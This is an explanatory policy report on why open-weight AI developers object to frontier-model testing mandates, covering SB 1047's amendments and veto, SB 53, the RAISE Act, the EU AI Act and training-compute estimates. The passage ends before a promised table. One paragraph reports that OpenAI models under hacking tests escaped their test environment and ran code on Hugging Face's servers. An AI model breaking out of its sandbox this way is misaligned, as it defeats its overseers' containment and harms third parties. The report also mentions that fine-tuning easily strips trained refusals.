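# Open-source developers' objections to safety-testing mandates for frontier AI models, and how regulators can accommodate them

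## Open-weight models, compute thresholds and testing mandates

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A testing mandate is a legal duty to assess a model, before or after its release, for severe risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have written rules for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Most of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers who publish weights have objected to such rules since California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) of 2024, which was vetoed after a campaign against it. Few of the laws that came out of this dispute require anyone to test a model.

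### What changes when weights go public

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Training gradually adjusts the weights, using huge quantities of text, to improve those predictions. Producing the weights costs much more than writing the program. Much of the program is common knowledge, so whoever has the weights has the model. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "model weight" as a number that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs, and New York and Illinois adopted the same definition.

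Most people use AI models through a company's service. OpenAI, for example, keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT private, and users send it requests and receive answers. The developer of a closed model can filter those requests and answers, ban a customer, and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. An open-weight developer lets users download the weights and run the model without its further involvement.

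Open-weight releases have "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Taking the file off a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The developer cannot see what users ask of a model that runs on their own machines. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove safeguards such as trained refusals easily and at minimal cost by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

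If developers lose all control of a model when they release it, that is a strong reason to test it beforehand. But open-weight developers cannot meet a duty that presupposes control after release. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Amendments limited that duty to copies in the developer's own control, but critics still called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Later state bills left out the shutdown requirement, but in September 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said that the state could still require an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

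"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lists open-weight models separately from Open Source AI in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). It reserves the term "Open Source AI" for systems that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share. The freedom to study is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Many developers publish weights but withhold the training data or some of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

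The state statutes do not draw the distinction or define either term. They define "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to others for modification or copying. Posting weights on a website therefore counts as deployment and brings the same duties to publish as launching a chatbot.

### Why lawmakers count computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The similarly named FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works.

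A developer can estimate its training compute well before there is a model to examine, because it has to reserve the chips before the run begins. The California Legislature made use of this by defining "frontier developer" to include anyone who has only started training but intends to use enough compute. A definition based on test scores could not cover these developers, because they have no model to test yet.

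Compute also roughly tracks capability. Özcan and colleagues call model size, a closely related measure, an imperfect proxy but note that substantially larger models are often more capable. A high threshold also spares small developers without anyone having to list them. The California statute's findings include the aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, traces the use of compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Most state bills still take the order's threshold as their reference point, and European negotiators used it as a benchmark. The states settled on 10^26 operations and the EU on 10^25.

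Compute is only a rough proxy for risk. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later, California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of the replacement law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

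The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses cyber capabilities rather than a compute threshold to determine which models are covered. Agencies are to build a classified set of benchmarks for these capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. This approach directly measures what officials worry about, instead of relying on a proxy. However, it requires a working model to test, and developers cannot determine for themselves whether their model is covered. They have to ask, which the order lets them do while the model is still under development.

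### Who the open-source developers are

Open-source developers have little in common beyond a stake in published weights. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in July 2025. Some were about 400 times larger than others. One developer seemed to want only a small model that was cheap to run, while another was explicitly working towards artificial general intelligence.

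Non-profit laboratories come closest to open source in the strict sense. EleutherAI, which began as an online volunteer group, and Ai2, the Seattle institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up, publish training data and code along with weights. They train with far less compute than the largest companies, so they fall below current thresholds. But they have few staff to spare, so compliance would burden them if a legislature lowered the thresholds enough to cover them.

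Hosts and foundations mostly distribute, fund or speak for other people's work. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the Linux Foundation, which gives large open-source projects a legal home, have long defended open software in politics. Their exposure to a testing mandate depends more on whether the law treats people who host or modify a model as its developers than on the cost of a test.

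Start-ups that build products on open models depend on other developers to keep publishing good ones. A testing mandate that does not cover these start-ups could still hurt them if it persuaded those developers to stop. Many people and companies build on open models. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, though that figure includes hobbyists as well as companies.

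The last group is large companies that publish weights for commercial reasons. Meta did so with its Llama models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, does so too. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish some of the strongest open-weight models. The biggest of these companies could afford almost any test a regulator is likely to require. When they object on behalf of "the open-source community", their argument may be right, but the costs they describe would often fall on EleutherAI rather than on them.

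American state law separates these groups by revenue and compute, regardless of openness. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has passed the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Developers above the compute threshold with less revenue must still publish a basic report on each model and report serious safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, but it has no exemption for publishing weights.

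### Which laws compel a test

A law can require a developer to test its model, let an outsider audit its conduct, or merely publish a document about how it manages risk. The table sorts six regimes by these duties.

| Regime | Test of the model | Outside audit | Published safety framework | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes, a risk assessment before release | Yes, every year | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
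| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, in-house or external | No; a voluntary code adds outside evaluation, with exceptions | Only through the voluntary code | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | None prescribed; developers must follow their own framework | No | Yes | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None prescribed; developers must follow their own framework | No | Yes | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
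| Illinois SB 315 | None prescribed; developers must follow their own framework | Yes, every year from 2028, of compliance | Yes, from 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No; developers may offer the government early access | No | No | Signed June 2, 2026; participation is voluntary |

The EU's AI Act is the only regime in force that makes testing a duty in its own right. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories also accept outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS describes a heated fight over even these requirements.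 Companies complained that the code went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of its working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The three state laws work differently. A large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It must then follow the framework and release a summary of the resulting assessments when it deploys a model. If it violates its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois. A company that has promised to test whether its model can help make bioweapons must therefore run that test. But the statutes specify only the topics a framework must cover and leave the contents to the developer, so a company that promises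 less testing has to do less. CSIS reasonably counts risk assessment among the duties common to every framework it compared, but under the American laws the developer chooses the tests.

Illinois is the first American state to require an auditor for frontier developers. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects qualified firms to be scarce at first. The auditor sees unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the statute and how good its internal controls are. The Act does not require the auditor to run the model, and a developer with a thin framework but well-kept records could pass.

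Legislators in New York and California considered stronger duties but dropped them. Both states' bills required third-party review at some stage, but the final texts do not. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have barred the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended law does not. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

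The best case for requiring only publication is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, as the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). That is a reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it is a much weaker objection to a general duty to test, with the methods set out somewhere easier to revise, which is roughly the European arrangement. Those who want more than publication can point to companies' record on voluntary testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. Özcan and colleagues argue that one company can release a model's weights after minimal evaluation even if another company would consider the model too dangerous to release.

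Enforcement is only beginning. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by January 1, 2027, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Government testing at the federal level is voluntary. The June 2026 order invites developers to give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. But the government also has compulsory powers, and ten days after the order it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing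 two Anthropic models. The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, and the later exclusion of open-weight models from the review was itself disputed.

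## Finding out what open-source developers object to

Some objections to a testing mandate are about its wording, which a drafter can change, while others are about having a mandate at all, which no redraft will resolve. Opponents' letters usually mix the two. To separate them, a regulator can check which draft an opponent had read, what change they asked for, and whether their opposition softened after they got it.

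SB 1047 is a good case for finding out what open-source developers object to, because its author, Senator Scott Wiener, kept amending it while critics were writing about it. Some critics attacked clauses that were soon removed, while others found real defects and still opposed the bill after Wiener fixed them.

### The bill and its critics

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final form, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model and, before releasing it, assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or an AI system that,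 with little human oversight, did things that would be crimes if a person did them; or other harms of comparable gravity. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Two rounds of amendments matter most. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote the main definitions and printed the old and new wording together, so readers can check which wording the critics were responding to. In August Wiener made a larger set of changes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

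The critics wanted different things. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published in June by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. It predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Stability AI, also preferred a different law, aimed at applications. But its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, written against an early draft, asked for three changes if legislators kept the bill's structure: an exemption that developers could actually use, duties limited to what a developer controls, and exceptions for open source.

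On August 2 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener seven objections to the bill, and added that it was unconstitutional and duplicated existing criminal law. Six days later Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent the most conciliatory of the letters. They called themselves strong proponents of effective AI regulation and asked for clearer terms, duties a developer could fulfil, consultation on the threshold, and a broader definition of open source. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, wrote *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) a week after the August amendments, and still thought that adjusting "a handful of provisions" would be enough. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google Brain, wanted legislators to regulate what people do with the technology rather than the technology itself.

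Nearly all of them had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz disclosed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the firm also launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Stability AI publishes model weights, and Hugging Face hosts weights published by others. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI companies. He also sits on the board of Amazon, which had put $4 billion into Anthropic, a developer of closed models, so his financial interests were mixed. On the other side, Fortune (2024) noted that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The center's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement and its worries about human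 extinction.

These interests help explain who wrote, but they don't reliably show who was right. Andreessen Horowitz made several of the worst errors about the bill's text but also found a flaw that Wiener had missed. The table shows whether the drafts support the main objections.

| Objection | Was it accurate when made? | After August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot shut down downloaded copies | Partly; the drafting was loose | Met |
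| Developers must certify a model's safety before it exists | Yes, but only to claim an exemption | Met in June |
| The threshold is arbitrary and could shift to catch small developers | Some of it; the broadest claims were misreadings | Partly met |
| Standards such as "reasonable" are vague | Yes | Partly met |
| Developers answer for what others do with a released model | Yes, though critics overstated it | Survived |
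| The law should regulate uses, not technology | A disagreement of principle | Survived |
| Closed incumbents gain | Plausible, but a prediction | Survived |
| Outsiders lose the chance to examine models | Plausible, but a prediction | Survived |

### Shutting down copies the developer no longer has

The objection to the "kill switch" got the most attention. The AI Alliance complained that the bill required a "full shutdown" without specifying how a developer could carry one out after other people had downloaded the weights.

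The draft that reached the Assembly committee in June defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on machines belonging to the developer or to the operator of a large computing cluster. It excluded models that people had obtained under a licence that involved no negotiation and no discretion by the licensor. This describes an ordinary open licence, but a reader could easily miss that. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusion unnecessarily hard to interpret.

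The committee replaced this with a list of three things a developer must be able to stop: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (July 1, 2024) that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and that developers would therefore have to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was.

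The firm read that line correctly but drew too large a conclusion from its sloppy drafting. The same draft counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer was a derivative that the developer did not control, and the duty did not apply to it. In August Wiener added the missing words, changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

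That settled the matter for most critics. Brooks, writing on August 23, mentioned shutdown only as a requirement of "earlier drafts". The final bill still required cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model to be able to cut off any customer using that power, including one running a downloaded model. Developers of open-weight models had no duty under this provision.

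### Certifying a model before it exists

The early drafts offered developers a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill. To claim it, a developer had to give reasonable assurance before training that the model would not have hazardous capabilities, even after outside experts modified it to elicit them. The AI Alliance said that few models, if any, could qualify, since fine-tuning can add almost any capability to a model. The Chamber of Commerce described a catch-22 in which developers had to test a model to get permission to train it.

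The Chamber was wrong that this would stop anyone from training, because the exemption was optional and a developer who could not claim it only had to follow the bill's other rules. The R Street coalition also exaggerated when it said that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*, his attack on the Andreessen Horowitz campaign, that the bill expressly stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty.

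The critics were right on the main point, and the committee agreed that it made little sense to judge a model before training it. It therefore abolished the exemption. The AI Alliance had wanted an exemption that open-source developers could use. Instead, the amended bill required everyone who trained a covered model to assess its risks, which left the alliance worse off even though the committee had accepted its criticism.

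### A threshold that shifts

The most alarming of several criticisms of the threshold came from Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm had noticed that the definition of a derivative set no minimum for how much a model had to be changed. But the duties fell on "developers", and the draft defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or had fine-tuned one with an enormous amount of computing power. The definition of a derivative determined which copies the original developer had to consider, and did not turn a start-up that adapted a model into a developer.

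The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold. It had compared models trained from scratch, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, with the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The limit for training from scratch was more than three times higher, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached it.

The complaint that officials could move the threshold had more merit. From 2027, the bill would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the compute figure. In his newsletter *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, Ng feared that an unelected board would change the rules arbitrarily, under pressure from lobbyists. Any change had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards and target the models that posed the greatest risk, and the division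 could not change the $100 million cost floor, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to say that the bill set no guardrails. Mozilla and its co-signers asked more modestly for clear statutory requirements to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with academics, businesses and the open-source community.

In August Wiener dropped the division and gave its power over the threshold to an existing agency, overseen by a board with a seat for the open-source community. He also added a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning. No agency could change that floor or the existing one, so the worry about small developers had much less basis.

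The R Street coalition had a different criticism, which the amendments did not address. Because computing gets cheaper, one company might train a model for $101 million and fall under the law, while a competitor that trained an equivalent model six months later for less than $100 million would not. The Assembly committee had seen the same problem and noted that legislators might have to lower the cost threshold one day. The criticism of the design is fair, but it implies that the bill would have covered too few models, which is the opposite of what most open-source developers feared.

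### What "reasonable" requires

Until August, the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face called this open-ended because the draft defined the phrase only by what it did not mean. Ng worried that a developer might take precautions that seemed sensible at the time, and a jury could decide years later, after opinion had shifted, that they had not been reasonable.

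Developers also had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, falsely told founders that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest but mistaken prediction would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument, that a company officer would have to swear to an estimate of how severe future harms might be, and lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable risk, making the statements less informative.

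Wiener made concessions on all of these points. He removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. The final bill listed considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill allowed penalties only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

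Brooks was still unhappy, because developers would learn what "reasonable" meant only from a jury. Most industries live with this uncertainty in negligence law, but they can look to decades of past cases, which a company deciding whether to publish a frontier model's weights could not do. The comparison with other developers might also have worked against openness. If most companies with comparable models kept their weights private, and could therefore monitor users and block suspicious requests, a court might have treated those measures as normal and their absence as careless. A drafter could fix that by having courts compare open-weight developers with one another, or by recognising specific tests as sufficient evidence of care.

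### Answering for what others do with a model

The most important remaining objection was about responsibility for modified models. Mozilla and its co-signers compared a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In an essay for Time, Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

These comparisons made the bill sound stricter than it was. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to promise that nobody would ever misuse a model. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and from August it also excluded harm that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have done the same damage without the developer's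 help. A ransom note would fall far short of the bill's definition of critical harm. Brooks exaggerated in the same way when he wrote that developers must "guarantee" that nobody could use their models to cause $500 million in economic losses. The bill counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI system acting with little supervision. He was right that it counted damage from a series of cyberattacks, not only from a single catastrophe.

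Still, the final bill gave developers duties concerning derivatives they did not control. Several clauses, including those on cybersecurity and incident reports, covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, but the clauses that mattered most to open-weight developers had no such limit. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place that stopped derivatives from causing critical harm, and they could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. They also could not use a licence to pass the liability on to users, because the bill voided any contract term that did so.

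Brooks directed his main complaint at the cybersecurity clause, where the limit on control did apply to derivatives. His complaint would have been stronger against the duty of care. He also objected to a requirement to trace a model's actions back to it, which he said would demand surveillance of users. The final text required only reasonable care to do this "to the extent reasonably possible", and little tracing is possible once the weights have been downloaded.

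The Assembly committee also had doubts about derivatives. As drafted in June, the bill made the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee's analysts wrote. They noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The original developer would have to anticipate the effects of far more fine-tuning than it takes to change a model's behaviour.

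The August amendments made the bill less clear. Read literally, the new definition of a fine-tuned derivative included only copies that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which would have left out nearly all of them. Brooks assumed it meant copies that had cost up to $10 million, which was probably the intention. Developers could not have relied on the mistake anyway, because the bill separately required them to test for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

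In practice, a careful developer would have fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. If even this version posed no unreasonable risk, the developer could have published the weights. If it did pose one, and no safeguard could survive further training, the developer could have complied only by keeping the weights private. Supporters wanted this outcome, while opponents disputed whether the law should ever require it. Opponents described the demand as impossible, but a developer could have met it by not publishing.

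The AI Alliance asked to limit duties to "instances where developers have control." Applied to the duty of care, that limit would have exempted developers from responsibility for a model as soon as they published its weights, however dangerous the model was. This is a much larger change than the correction that fixed the shutdown clause, although the two sound similar. Anyone who thinks developers should always be free to publish would need the exemption to accept the bill, but it is unacceptable to anyone who thinks certain models are too dangerous to publish. Specifying which modifications a test must anticipate can reduce this disagreement but cannot remove it.

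### Objections that no wording can meet

Ng mainly objected that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology. He argued that a model's developer cannot know what people will build with it, and that safety depends much more on how the model is used than on the model itself. Answer.AI, a small laboratory that builds on open models, made the same argument in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), and wanted rules for high-risk fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

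The argument works well for those fields, because a hospital or a court is easy to find, has a reputation to protect and will usually obey a rule about how it may use AI. It works badly for the harms that SB 1047 covered, because someone already committing a serious crime by making a biological weapon will not be deterred by a rule about applications. Andreessen Horowitz cited the federal laws against such weapons as evidence that the bill was unnecessary, but those laws mostly allow the government to punish people afterwards. The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last point at which the law can count on dealing with someone who will cooperate.

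Several critics expected the bill to help companies that sell access to closed models. Ng accused some of these companies of lobbying for regulation to hold back free competitors. Much of Big Tech opposed the bill, as did trade associations such as TechNet, which makes his accusation less plausible. But the bill could still have favoured closed developers that hadn't lobbied for it, because they could have shown reasonable care by monitoring their users and banning some of them, which open-weight developers could not do. Opponents' ultimate fear, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, was that Meta would stop publishing its models to reduce its liability and leave start-ups with nothing to build on.

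Andreessen Horowitz also argued, less convincingly, that any guidelines from the draft's advisory committee on open-source AI could only add to the burden on open models, because every developer already had to meet the bill's minimum standards. But guidelines can also explain an easier way to meet an existing standard. The firm had good reason to want such guidelines, since it had complained earlier in the same letter that nobody could tell what the standards required.

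Finally, critics warned that the bill would reduce outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can examine how an open-weight model works, find its flaws and repeat each other's experiments. The R Street coalition said that open models had played an essential part in safety research, and Mozilla and its co-signers added that regulators also find them easier to test. These benefits are real, but the bill gave them little recognition. It prohibited only "unreasonable" risks, and courts often weigh an activity's benefits when deciding what is reasonable, but it did not list research value among the considerations. However, the bill would not have affected any model available at the time. Researchers would have lost open access only to future models that failed the test, and open access to those models would also have helped attackers.

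### What the amendments changed, and why Newsom vetoed the bill

The August amendments addressed much of what the critics had written but won over few of them. Ng conceded that some revisions had made the bill "less bad" but still called it harmful, and the AI Alliance asked for a veto. Wiener had replaced the phrase that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face found vague and softened the duty they found impossible. The final text also dropped the definition of open source that they considered too narrow, instead of broadening it. Mozilla (2024) still warned of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem in an August 30 update to the post that carried the letter.

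It seems unfair to conclude that Mozilla and its co-signers would have opposed any bill. They had said from the start that this bill's fundamental structure needed to change, and had named its treatment of derivatives as a particular problem. The wording improved, but the structure stayed the same. Ng is more likely to have opposed any bill, because he objected to regulating models at all. It is harder to tell with Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener complained in July that neither the firm nor Y Combinator had sent him a detailed proposal, and the firm's reply in August was almost entirely criticism, with little alternative language.

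Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, for reasons that overlapped only slightly with theirs. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because small models might be dangerous too. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions. He did not mention open source, derivatives or shutdown.

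Newsom's point about high-risk settings resembles Ng's argument about uses, but his point about small models could justify a change that open-source developers would not want. If size is a poor guide to danger, lawmakers could extend the law to smaller models, including those from non-profit laboratories such as EleutherAI. Newsom also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before California acts, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He therefore did not endorse the open-source case when he vetoed the bill, even though open-source groups had campaigned for the veto.

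After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This time legislators avoided the hardest dispute instead of resolving it. SB 53 lets developers decide what goes in their safety plans, so an open-weight developer can choose how far to consider what others might do to its model.

### The objections in 2026

Now that the shutdown clause and the perjury penalty are gone, most of the objections raised in 2026 are ones that no change of wording could resolve. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (July 2026) repeated in its subtitle the complaint that AI policy "keeps regulating the wrong thing". The article followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even sceptics judged Kimi K3 about equal to the best public models from earlier in the year.

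Yacine Jernite, who heads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, challenged the word "frontier" in a February 2026 talk, *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*. He asked who benefits when people speak of a single frontier, and argued that the term implies that bigger is better and that AI development should be centralised. He proposed other frontiers, such as efficiency, transparency and scientific specialisation. One of his examples was an Alibaba coding model built on a base model that cost less than $1.5 million to train.

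This objection is more fundamental than the complaints about SB 1047's threshold because it questions whether lawmakers are looking at the right models. Like Newsom's veto message, it also implies that a law aimed at the most expensive models could miss dangerous ones, since a cheap model that can do impressive work may also be able to do dangerous work. Jernite's examples therefore weaken the case for singling out the largest developers, but not the case for testing.

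In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, in calling for the United States to develop more open models. It gave competition, local control and lower costs as its reasons, and did not ask for any exemption from testing in its announcement. A regulator should not count it among the opponents of a mandate. Its reasons would weigh against a mandate only if testing led developers to publish fewer models, and the announcement contains no evidence about that.

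Commercial interests are at least as strong as they were in 2024. Hugging Face now has more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz. In it, Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, called for competition instead of consolidation. He has also blamed American laboratories for falling behind China in open models by building "in silos". The Next Web called this a convenient view for a company whose entire business is hosting open models, but found it hard to dismiss after what happened to Hugging Face in July.

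OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities when the models used several previously unknown software flaws to escape from the test environment and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The Next Web took the incident as support for Delangue because the models belonged to a closed developer. But the computer scientist Yoav Artzi, although he says he depends on open models for his own research, saw an advantage in that. He wrote in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that when a model breaks into someone's system, it is valuable to have a liable party to turn to, and Hugging Face had one.

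## Setting the threshold: which open-weight releases it catches

Newsom and Jernite both doubted that lawmakers were looking at the right models. To judge whether a compute threshold catches the right ones, a drafter needs to know how much compute real models took to train. Many developers don't disclose that figure, but outsiders can often estimate it for open-weight models with one multiplication.

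### Estimating training compute

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula for training compute, C = 6 × N × D. C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

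Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later, has 671 billion parameters but needed less than a tenth of the compute. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, divided into many small networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, using 37 billion parameters. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

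Most large open-weight models since then have the same design. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, which Moonshot AI trained on 15.5 trillion tokens using about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens to make the model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), bringing the total to about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate because we lack a token count. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Using the total instead of the active count in the formula would overestimate its compute 27-fold. Training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens but would need 160 trillion to reach 10^26. If Moonshot used about as much data as for K2.5, training took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

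Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The formula leaves out this compute, but California's SB 53 counts it along with the original run. An estimate from the formula is therefore good enough to tell 10^25 from 10^26, but not to settle a close case. Publishing the weights doesn't settle it either, because the downloaded file shows how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on.

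### Where the open-weight models fall

The table includes two other large models from 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Moonshot's K2, has 23 billion. For models without a token count, the table shows how much training data would take them past 10^25.

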